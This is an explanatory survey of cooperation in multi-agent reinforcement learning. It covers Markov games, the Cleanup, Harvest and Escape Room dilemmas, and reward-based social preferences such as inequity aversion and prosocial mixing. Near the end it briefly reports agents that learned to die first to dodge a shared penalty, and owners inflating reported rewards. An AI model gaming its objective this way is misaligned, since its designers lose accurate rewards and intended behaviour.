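# Cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning with and without access to other agents' rewards

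## What a learning agent can know about another agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment. Each agent's actions affect what the others observe and the rewards they receive. Because all the agents are still learning, none can assume that the others will keep behaving as they do now.

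In many multi-agent environments, each agent has its own reward, and these rewards partly conflict. Agents that pursue only their own reward then tend to earn less than they all could have. Many remedies make each agent's objective depend on the others' rewards, for instance by penalizing it for earning more or less than they do. Critics argue that an agent can rarely observe another's rewards outside a simulation, and they have built methods that use only observed behaviour. The two groups sometimes mean different things by "access to rewards", so the term needs defining first.

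### The Markov game

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a version for N agents that each observe only part of the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state s. Agent i receives an observation oⁱ = O(s, i), which may cover only the patch of map around it, and picks an action aⁱ according to its policy πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ), which gives every action a probability. All agents act at the same time. The state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and agent i receives the reward rⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ).

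Each agent has its own reward function, but the reward it gets can depend on every agent's actions. Purely cooperative problems are simpler in this respect. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) models them with one joint reward for the whole team, so no agent has a private reward to disclose.

Each agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, E[rⁱ₀ + γrⁱ₁ + γ²rⁱ₂ + …], where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) sets γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward five hundred steps away for less than 1%.

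Most agents in this literature are actor-critic learners. They have a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic), which estimates the expected return from the current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the agent makes that action more likely. An independent learner uses only its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

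### Five things one agent might have about another

An independent learner has only its own experience. Anything more has to come from somewhere, and what agent i might receive about agent j comes in five kinds:

- The reward function of j, meaning the rule that assigns rewards to states and actions. With it, i can work out what j would earn in situations that have never come up.
- The rewards that j actually received. These are a running record of how j is doing, without the reasons. The numbers alone do not tell i what j would have earned somewhere else.
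- The policy or value network of j. The policy network gives the probability of each of j's actions in any situation that i feeds into it, imaginary ones included. The value network gives the return that j expects.
- The observations and actions of j. One step of them (what j observed, what it did, what it observed next) is a transition. Transitions can cover parts of the map that i has never seen, but they come without a number attached.
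- Only what enters i's own view. Here j is a figure on i's part of the map, and i learns nothing about it once it walks off the edge.

Most methods described as depending on other agents' rewards need only the rewards those agents received, not their reward functions. Hughes and colleagues keep a running sum of each agent's past rewards and compare the sums. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine social dilemma games, includes two other methods of this kind, both of which take as input only the rewards agents received at the current step. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes its method as working without access to another agent's "reward function", but the earlier work it contrasts this with only let agents view the rewards others had obtained, which is a weaker assumption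 than access to the function.

One kind of information about an agent can also reveal another. An accurate critic satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state, so an agent that has j's critic and observes j's transitions can solve for j's average reward at each step. Withholding j's rewards therefore hides little if j's critic is shared. Mohamed and colleagues withhold the other agents' critics and network parameters as well as their rewards, so agents cannot recover the rewards this way.

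### Training time and execution time

A second, independent distinction is between training, when an agent updates its networks, and execution, when it only uses them to act. Information can be available in only one of these phases.

Amato divides methods by whether they allow agents to pool information during both training and execution, during training only, or never. Pooling in training only is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and it is the most common arrangement. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the usual assumption is that training happens in a simulator, where the central information is available, and execution happens in the real environment, where it isn't. The standard example is a critic with privileged inputs. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, agent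 i's critic computes V(hⁱ, c), where hⁱ is the agent's own history and c is shared information such as everyone's observations and actions. The policy does not take c as input, and the agent needs the critic only for learning, so it can execute the policy without either.

It is not settled what c may contain. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the arrangement. He counts as central information anything that agents lack during execution, such as other agents' policies, their parameters or a joint value estimate. By that standard, another agent's rewards also qualify. A reader told only that a method "uses centralised training" can therefore infer little about which of the five kinds of information it needs. The methods below illustrate this. Jaques and colleagues give an agent extra reward for actions that change what others do. In *Learning to Incentivize Other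 Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents learn to reward one another for useful behaviour.

| Method | What an agent learns from, beyond its own experience | What it acts on, beyond its own observation |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, inequity aversion | Every agent's received rewards, smoothed over time | The same smoothed rewards |
| Jaques and colleagues, basic version | Other agents' policy networks | Other agents' actions |
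| Jaques and colleagues, with a learned model of others | Other agents' actions | Other agents' previous actions |
| Yang and colleagues, ideal version | Other agents' parameters and gradients | Other agents' actions, to decide what to pay them |
| Yang and colleagues, decentralised version | Other agents' observations, actions and received rewards | Other agents' actions, to decide what to pay them |
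| Mohamed and colleagues, self-referenced preferences | Other agents' observations and actions | Nothing |

The decentralised version of Yang and colleagues' method has no central trainer but still requires each agent to observe or estimate the others' rewards. The basic version of Jaques and colleagues' method doesn't use other agents' rewards, but it needs access to their policy networks, which is no less intrusive. Their later version comes closest to using only what an agent can see for itself. It predicts others' actions from the agent's own view and gives the bonus only for influence on agents inside that view, though every agent still receives all the others' most recent actions. Mohamed and colleagues' method needs no information from other agents at execution. In training, however, each agent receives the contents of every other agent's window, even in the experiments where its own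 view is limited to a 15 × 15 window of the map.

Most of these demands are easy to meet when agents train in a simulator and stop learning before they are deployed. Amato notes that fully decentralised learning is the only option for agents that must learn during deployment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of traffic applications, likewise warns that centralised training may be infeasible where privacy and limited observability are critical.

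### Sequential social dilemmas

Conflicting rewards alone do not make a dilemma. Hughes and colleagues sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and ask what each kind earns as the number of cooperators changes. Write C(k) for the average payoff of an agent that cooperates while k of the other N − 1 agents cooperate, and D(k) for the payoff of an agent that defects in the same company. (Their notation counts cooperators in the whole group, which comes to the same thing.) A Markov game with these policies is a sequential social dilemma when three conditions hold:

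- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating together beats being the only cooperator.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small, when k is large, or both. For small k the motive is fear of exploitation; for large k it is greed.

A plot of the two curves is a Schelling diagram. Nobody can write the cooperating and defecting policies by hand for a game that lasts a thousand steps, so Hughes and colleagues trained them by changing the environment. In one game, they removed some agents' ability to do the communal work and gave the rest a small group reward. In another, they stopped some agents from harvesting where the resource was scarce. The payoffs of the trained policies then had the shape that the definition requires.

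### Three test games

Cleanup, Commons Harvest and Escape Room recur throughout this work, but the versions differ in map size, number of agents and field of view. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, each with a 15 × 15 window, while Mohamed and colleagues mostly let every agent see everything. Yang and colleagues ran Cleanup on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 maps. Because of these differences, collective returns (the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode) can usually be compared only within a paper.

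In Cleanup (also written Clean Up), an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a river elsewhere on the map. In Hughes and colleagues' version, new waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the river. Apple growth slows linearly as waste builds up and stops at 40%, the level at which every episode starts. (Their supplement gives the apple probability as 0.125x for a river with saturation x, which would make apples grow faster as waste increases; the main text describes the relationship correctly.) An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam but earns no reward for doing so.

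An independent learner has two reasons not to clean the river. It struggles to connect cleaning with a benefit that arrives later and in another place, and the apples go to whoever is in the field. When Mohamed and colleagues trained five independent agents, the group collected an average of 248 apples per episode, with large differences between runs. Agents with a benevolent preference computed from one another's true rewards collected about 1,530. On Yang and colleagues' small maps, however, ordinary actor-critic agents, which could also give each other rewards, did learn to clean, and then competed for the apples.

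Cooperating in Commons Harvest, or Harvest, takes restraint rather than the work required in Cleanup. Apples are again worth 1, but they regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty cell refills with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples lie within two steps of it, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. Regrowth therefore takes an average of 20 steps beside three or more apples and 200 beside a lone apple. If there are no apples within two steps, the cell never refills, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch.

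An agent that eats an apple gains 1 at once, while the loss comes later and falls on everybody. An agent that holds back can't be sure its neighbour won't take the apple instead. Mohamed and colleagues' seven independent agents stripped the map almost immediately. In episodes of 1,000 steps, they ate their apples at step 46 on average and collected 211 between them, compared with 744 for the most productive agents with access to others' rewards. Harvest also has a fining beam, as does Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 and the target loses 50, so agents can punish one another, but doing so lowers the group's total reward.

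Escape Room is much smaller. Yang and colleagues introduced it, and Mohamed and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which each of N agents chooses at every step to stay, go to the lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least half of the agents pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing at it earns 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. With five agents the best possible outcome is three at the lever and two at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. (In the original, any movement costs 1 as long as too few agents pull.)

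Delay doesn't cause this failure, because the door opens at once. If five untrained agents choose among the three actions at random, an agent at the door finds at least three of the other four at the lever about one time in nine. Going to the door therefore earns it about 1.1 on average, while pulling the lever always loses 1. Every agent learns to pull the lever less, and soon the door never opens. Mohamed and colleagues' independent agents ended with a collective return of −0.3 out of 17, and Yang and colleagues' agents either stayed where they started or went straight for the door.

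Escape Room fits the formal definition of a dilemma only loosely. If all five agents pull the lever, no one is at the door and each loses 1, which is worse than if they all did nothing. Cooperation here has to mean dividing up the roles, and unless the agents take turns over many episodes, those at the lever would be better off if nobody cooperated.

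## Social preferences computed from other agents' rewards

An independent learner's objective includes only its own reward, so a learner that stays in Cleanup's apple field does not take into account that the agent cleaning the river earns nothing. Several methods change this objective by combining the agent's own reward with a social preference, a term that depends on how the other agents are doing. The game and the rewards it gives stay the same. All the preferences below need only the rewards that other agents received.

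### Inequity aversion

The first of these preferences comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people exploit a strong bargaining position in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining, and why they pay to punish free riders. They showed that both patterns make sense if some people care about equity. In their model, player i in a group of N has the utility

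Uᵢ = rᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over all the other players j. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, and β sets the penalty for being ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt take α to be at least as large as β, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

Suppose a cleaner gets 0 apples and a harvester gets 4, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for both. The cleaner's utility is 0 − 1 × 4 = −4, and the harvester's is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the harvester did some of the cleaning, it might get 3 apples and the cleaner 2. The harvester's utility would then be 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is higher than before even though it has one apple fewer.

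The cleaner can also eliminate the harvester's lead by firing the fining beam, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the harvester's. If the cleaner has only the penalty for being behind, firing raises its utility from −4 to −1, although the group's total reward falls from 4 to −47. If it also has the penalty for being ahead, firing lowers its utility to −23.5, because it is now 45 ahead. The same formula can therefore favour sharing or punishment, depending on the weights.

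The formula assumes that everyone is paid once, at the same time. In a Markov game, agents eat their apples at different steps, so comparing rewards step by step would mostly record who happened to eat just now. This is why Hughes and colleagues compare running sums of past rewards:

eⱼᵗ = γλeⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At each step an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties, which are computed from e instead of r. (The published equation has a misprinted index in the penalty for being ahead.) The computation uses one number per agent per step. Hughes and colleagues' agents also observe these numbers while acting, but agents in the methods below need such numbers only for learning.

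The best weights in Hughes and colleagues' search were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although β is small, its penalty recurs at every step until the apple's contribution to the running sum has faded. If γλ were 0.9, an apple that nobody else matched would reduce its eater's reward by 0.05 at once and by 0.5 in total.

### Why the two penalties solve different games

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tried the two penalties separately. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's collective return was high. The penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation in this game.

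The results in Harvest were nearly the opposite. The penalty for being behind brought a much larger improvement than the penalty for being ahead, which helped only a little even when all five agents had it. A single agent with the penalty for being behind was enough, because it fined the others for overharvesting. The group ate many more apples as a result, but the fines offset a large part of the gain.

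How many agents need the preference therefore depends on the penalty. One agent that fines others can change the behaviour of four selfish ones, but an agent that cleans because it dislikes being ahead is easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues say in one place that a large proportion of the group must dislike being ahead, and in another that the whole group must.

Part of the explanation is what an agent can do to reduce each penalty. In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead is to clean, since this produces apples for others to eat. Fining a free rider may push it to try something new, but it doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, the cooperative act is to leave an apple alone. How far this narrows the gap in rewards depends on a layout of apples that changes quickly, so the penalty for being ahead is a noisy signal, but a fine can immediately follow the greedy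 act.

Hughes and colleagues also give a simple model for large groups. In the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d greater than c. If a share x of the group cooperates, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x. A defector with a penalty of weight w for being ahead of this average then has the utility

d − w(d − c)x

This is less than c when x is greater than 1/w. With w = 2, an agent does better immediately by cooperating once more than half the group cooperates. With w at or below 1, it never does. When rewards arrive steadily, the running sum makes the effective weight β/(1 − γλ), so a small β can still produce a large w. The model implies that the penalty for being ahead can encourage cooperation only if some agents already cooperate. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces these cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

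The penalty for being behind requires the opposite starting condition. It directly makes cooperators worse off, so it can only help by leading agents to fine others, mainly defectors. Agents in Harvest learn to be greedy first, which gives an agent with this penalty someone to fine. The argument fits both games, but Hughes and colleagues proposed it to explain results they already had, and two games provide limited evidence.

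The explanation based on timing has better experimental support. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, the penalty no longer helped. When they delayed the penalty for being behind in Harvest, agents stopped policing effectively. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. The penalty arrives as soon as an agent takes the last apples in a patch, so the agent does not have to connect this action with a shortage hundreds of steps later.

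Three small two-player games isolate the preferences from these learning problems. The players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents with the penalty for being ahead gave apples away, even from their own store. Agents with the penalty for being behind destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Ordinary agents neither gave apples away nor destroyed the other player's.

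### Adding another agent's reward to one's own

Inequity aversion responds to gaps, so another agent's gain can count as a loss. If two agents have four apples each and one finds a fifth, the other's utility falls. A prosocial reward counts the same apple as a gain for both. In the two-player version by Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, an agent maximises

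Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

where Rⱼ is the other player's reward and α now means the agent's level of prosociality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. The only additional information it needs is the reward its partner received.

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied stag hunts, in which each player either hunts a stag or forages. Two hunters earn h each, and two foragers earn m each. If one player hunts and the other forages, the hunter earns g and the forager earns c, with h > c ≥ m > g. Everyone hunting and everyone foraging are both stable outcomes, because no player gains by switching alone. Players earn more by hunting together, but foraging is safer, and selfish learners often settle on it.

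When h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability at least 0.75. With α = 0.5, the agent also counts the loss that its foraging would cause a partner who went hunting. The required probability then falls to 0.375, so the pair can reach joint hunting even when each agent is much less confident that the other will hunt.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if just one of the two agents has a sufficiently high α, learning converges only to joint hunting, except from extreme starting beliefs. This is useful to a designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's payoff. For the guarantee to hold, hunting must be at least as good for the prosocial agent as foraging even when its partner forages, which requires α ≥ (m − g)/(c − g). In their matrix experiments c equals m, so the guarantee requires α = 1. They preferred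 values up to 0.5, because an agent that nearly ignores its own reward may sacrifice it without increasing the total. At 0.5, prosociality made joint hunting more likely but did not guarantee it, and one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

Results for larger groups were mixed. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everybody hunted. When every agent played every other, making a single agent prosocial had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, where the least effort anyone makes determines the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

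Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried four two-player games with many steps, including a version of Atari Pong. Prosociality generally helped, but the effect of making only one agent prosocial depended on how easily agents could find the cooperative outcome through random play. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game where plants became more valuable if both players waited, since agents moving at random often picked a mature plant. It did little in a grid-world stag hunt, where two untrained agents seldom stepped on the stag together.

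These conditions favour a prosocial agent, because once it hunts reliably, a selfish partner does best to hunt too. In Cleanup, however, a selfish partner does best to stay in the orchard while the prosocial agent cleans. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma.

Many later methods use a version for groups. In the notation of Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, agent i learns from

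(1 − λ)rᵢ + λ · SW(r₁, …, rᴺ)

where λ is now the degree of prosociality and SW is a measure of the group's welfare, such as the sum of all rewards. In their five-agent Harvest, selfish agents collected about 200 apples per episode. Agents that learned from the plain sum collected the most of any method tested, ahead of more elaborate methods that collected over 800.

A high total reward can still be split very unequally. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can also sacrifice itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, while the sacrifice gives the other player 21 and the one who makes it nothing. As λ rose, the agents learned to cooperate at 0.4, but at 0.9 one of them began to sacrifice itself, which raised the total by only one point. In Harvest, raising λ increased the number of apples but could also make their distribution less equal.

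Replacing the sum with the smallest reward in the group is meant to protect the worst-off agent. Applied to each step's rewards, this failed badly in Harvest because somebody eats nothing at almost every step, so the minimum hardly ever rises above zero. Ivanov and colleagues instead took the minimum of the agents' expected future returns. The group then collected slightly fewer apples than with the sum of those returns but shared them much more evenly. This version requires a value estimate for every agent during training, so it needs more information than the plain mixture.

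### Aiming for a particular split

Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, lets the designer choose what division of rewards an agent should aim for. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent's angle θ is 0° if it earns all the reward, 45° if it earns as much as the others' average, and 90° if it earns nothing while others earn something. Each agent has a target angle θ* and receives its own reward minus w · |θ* − θ|, where w sets the strength of the preference. The method smooths the rewards over time before comparing them, as Hughes and colleagues do.

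In the earlier example, the cleaner is at 90° and the harvester at 0°. If both aim for 45°, they receive the same penalty, whereas inequity aversion with the weights above subtracts 4 from the cleaner's reward and 2 from the harvester's. The angle also does not reflect the size of the rewards. A harvester with 400 apples beside a cleaner with none is still at 0° and receives the same penalty as a harvester with 4.

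McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, while in others the targets varied around a mean between 15° and 75°. The table gives average collective returns and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything.

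| Population's targets | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists, with a target of 90°, earned a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Even if every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents must eat them for the group to earn any reward. Most agents learned to work for the group, and a few specialised in eating.

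McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their results more clearly support altruism that is strong but not total. Across all populations, the mixed ones had a higher median return than the uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup), but the design doesn't separate diversity from the average target. The mixed populations that did best had a mean target of 75°, which no uniform population had. The only mean that both kinds share is 45°, where the mixed populations earned somewhat more in HarvestPatch and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with a high mean, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

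The collapse of the 45° agents in Cleanup is also hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues' success there, because both preferences favour equal rewards and both teams used groups of five. One possible reason is that McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only altruistic agents, so it may have been wrong for agents that seek equality. Another is that their agents met changing partners rather than the same four every time.

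In two of the mixed populations, agents with higher targets also behaved more cooperatively. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch unharvested and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting out. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

### Combining altruism and fairness

If a sum tolerates sacrifice and a preference for equality tolerates shared poverty, an obvious next step is to combine them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do so with a formula that economists use for preferences over several goods. For two agents it is

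u = (α · Rₒwnᵖ + (1 − α) · Rₒₜₕₑᵣᵖ)^(1/p)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower α means more altruism. The exponent p controls fairness. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and as p falls, the smaller return counts for more. (Wei and colleagues describe p = 0 as indifference to inequality, but by their formula that is p = 1. Near 0 the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean.)

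With the settings used for Cleanup, α = 0.3 and p = 0.2, a harvester that earns 4 beside a cleaner that earns 0 has a utility of about 0.01, and the cleaner has a utility of about 0.67. If they earned 2 each, both would have a utility of 2.

Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion uses running sums of rewards already received, whereas Wei and colleagues use each agent's discounted return from the current step onwards, so an action gets credit for what it later brings to everybody. Calculating these returns still requires every agent's rewards for the rest of the episode. The agents need those rewards only for learning, because the policy's only input is the agent's own view of the map.

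The main experiments had only two agents. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with Wei and colleagues' method and in two with inequity aversion. When both agents learned from the average of their rewards, one cleaned and the other harvested in all ten runs. Those pairs cleaned almost as much as Wei and colleagues' agents but collected about 180 apples per episode, compared with 310. The advantage over inequity aversion was smaller in the normal version, where both agents cleaned in six runs rather than three.

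Varying the two parameters separately showed that more weight on the other agent's return led to more cleaning, although equality collapsed when the weight became extreme. More weight on fairness spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, altruism accounted for most of the benefit, and the fairness exponent made little difference in groups of five until Wei and colleagues set it to −10. There is no comparable test of five agents in Cleanup, where a group has more ways to divide the work.

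Wei and colleagues also mention that methods that add in other agents' rewards learn more slowly when those rewards have almost nothing to do with an agent's own actions, because they are then noise. Their agents did learn more slowly than the alternatives.

### When the agents are unequal

The agents that learned these preferences in Cleanup and Harvest all had the same abilities and earned the same reward for an apple, so a gap in rewards was reasonable evidence that one agent was contributing less than another. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this inference fails when the agents differ.

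Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player serves five extra years whatever happens, because of a previous conviction. If this player betrays a partner who cooperates, the traitor gets −5 and the partner −3, where each unit is a year in prison. This is the traitor's best possible outcome and the partner's worst, but the partner's reward is still higher by two, so inequity aversion would penalise the partner for being ahead.

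Demir and colleagues make three changes. First, they rescale each agent's running sum to the range that agent has experienced:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

In the example, the traitor now scores 1 and the partner 0. Second, they multiply the social term by a weight for each type of agent, so that agents with more influence on the environment have a stronger preference. Third, they restrict whose rewards an agent can read. Each agent gets the current rescaled sums of the agents inside its 11 × 11 window. For agents outside the window, it copies the most recent value held by one of its visible neighbours, so old values spread through the group.

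In a Harvest game with ten agents, five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others ate the apples. With social value orientation and a target angle of 45°, the low-reward agents used a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. They aimed it mainly at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the reward gap as their preference required. The modified methods eliminated both problems, and the groups also earned more and kept their apples for longer.

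In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins of both colours and ended with an average return of about zero. With the modified version of inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and learned this faster than with the original version.

Demir and colleagues changed all three things at once, so their comparisons with the original methods cannot show how much each one contributes. They did not include a rescaled version with full access to everyone's rewards, which is needed to measure how much limiting feedback to neighbours reduces performance. Coins cannot be used to measure this, because each agent's window covers the whole grid. The rescaling can also make an agent that has always done badly look prosperous after a slight improvement, because its maximum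 is low. The designers still had to choose the weights for each type of agent by hand.

Demir and colleagues' approach removes the need for every agent's information at every step. Visible neighbours still have to report how much reward they have been receiving, in rescaled form, and pass on the information they hold about other agents. An agent could not get these numbers just by watching its neighbours, although Demir and colleagues describe the approach as removing the need for direct access to other agents' internal information.

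### What exact rewards provide

Reward access gives all these methods the exact rewards that the preference compares. The agent doesn't have to see another agent eat an apple or guess what the apple was worth to it. In Demir and colleagues' Harvest, the same apple gives one agent three times the reward it gives another, but eating it looks the same. Access also provides these rewards immediately, which matters because a delay completely cancelled the benefit in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

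Even an exact reward records only what an agent received. It doesn't show whether the agent cooperated, as the example of the two prisoners illustrates, or whether one point is worth as much to one agent as to another. Training on other agents' rewards can also produce unwanted behavior. In a survival game, Ivanov and colleagues gave agents a reward of −1 for dying and trained them on the sum of both agents' rewards. Each agent learned to die first, because its own episode then ended before the other's −1 could count against it.

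## Why reward access is called unrealistic, and when it is not

Every social preference described so far needs access to other agents' rewards, and critics doubt that an agent could get this outside a simulation. Jaques and colleagues list the sharing of reward functions among the field's long-standing unrealistic assumptions, and write that assuming agents can view and optimise for each other's rewards "may be unrealistic". Mohamed and colleagues give examples and describe another agent's reward as a signal that "exists in simulation but rarely outside it". These remarks combine several separate objections. A company that owns all the agents can ignore most of them, but the problem of comparing different agents' rewards remains even when every owner is honest.

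### Whether there is a reward to read

Mohamed and colleagues start from the observation that people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Likewise, an agent that shares a road with human drivers can watch what they do, but it has no measure of their rewards to compare with its own.

Artificial agents are different because someone wrote the code that computes their rewards. While an agent is learning, its reward exists on some computer, and another program could read it. Once the agent stops learning, its reward may no longer be computed, since a finished policy needs only observations. Hughes and colleagues' agents, however, act on everyone's smoothed rewards, so anyone who deployed them would have to keep computing those rewards in the real environment.

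Rewards are unusually easy to infer in the common test games. In Cleanup, every agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, so an agent that sees another eat an apple has seen everything that determines the reward. Mohamed and colleagues explicitly require in their main experiments that rewards come from events that appear in an agent's transitions, and that all agents get the same reward for the same event. Their agents still have to learn which events are rewarded, but withholding rewards hides much less here than it would if agents got different rewards for the same event.

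Players' tastes do differ in Allelopathic Harvest, a game from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games and tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules. Sixteen players eat red, green and blue berries. Each player earns a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and by default eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of them there are, so a map with a single colour produces ripe berries three times as fast as an even mix. The players therefore gain from agreeing on a colour but disagree about which one.

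An observer can see a player eat a red berry but not whether the player received a reward of 1 or 2. The player's planting choices are a clue to which berries it prefers. But planting takes time that the player could spend eating, and a player that leaves planting to others gives no such clue.

### Agents with different owners

Mohamed and colleagues' second example is autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to explain the purpose of its tests. A manufacturer trains a fleet of self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or most of the traffic. The proportion can change from one day to the next, for instance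 if a competitor recalls its cars.

In this example, the manufacturer can read only its own cars' rewards. Its reward access therefore depends on its share of the traffic, and its method has to work at every share.

A car's owner can have a reason to disclose its reward. Disclosure can be risky, since a competitor may exploit what it learns about the car's objectives. But if the other cars are prosocial, a car benefits when they can predict that cutting in front of it would greatly reduce its reward. It would benefit even more if they overestimated the reduction, so the owner also has a reason to lie about the reward.

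### Exaggerated rewards and missing units

Suppose an agent chooses between two options. The first gives it 3 and the other agent 0, and the second gives each of them 1. An agent that maximises the sum of rewards takes the first option, because the total is 3 rather than 2. If the other agent multiplies every reward it reports by 10, the first option still appears to be worth 3, but the second appears to be worth 1 + 10 = 11, so the agent takes the second. The other agent gains 1 and the agent making the choice loses 2. Any factor above 2 would have the same effect.

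Watching the other agent would not expose the lie. An agent that maximises 10r makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises r, so the inflated rewards fit its behaviour as well as the true ones do. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its behaviour either, as long as the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. (If it can, a bonus at every step gives it a reason to prolong the episode.)

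Economists know this from the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which a person's choices between gambles determine their utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. If u describes the choices, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. The choices therefore show how much a person gains from one change relative to another, but not whether one person gains more than someone else.

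Honest agents have this problem too. If one developer gives its agent a reward of 1 for an apple and another gives 100, neither is lying, but an agent that maximises the sum will value the second agent's apples a hundred times as much. Developers have no reason to coordinate on a unit, because the choice of unit makes little difference to a self-interested learner. Agapiou and colleagues normalise their agents' value estimates with a component called PopArt, which lets them use the same training settings in games with very different reward scales.

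In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, two of the five agents value an apple at 2. If apples are an agent's only source of reward, doubling their value only changes the unit and gives the agent no reason to behave differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, by contrast, a player's favourite berry is worth twice as much to that player as other berries, which affects what the player should plant.

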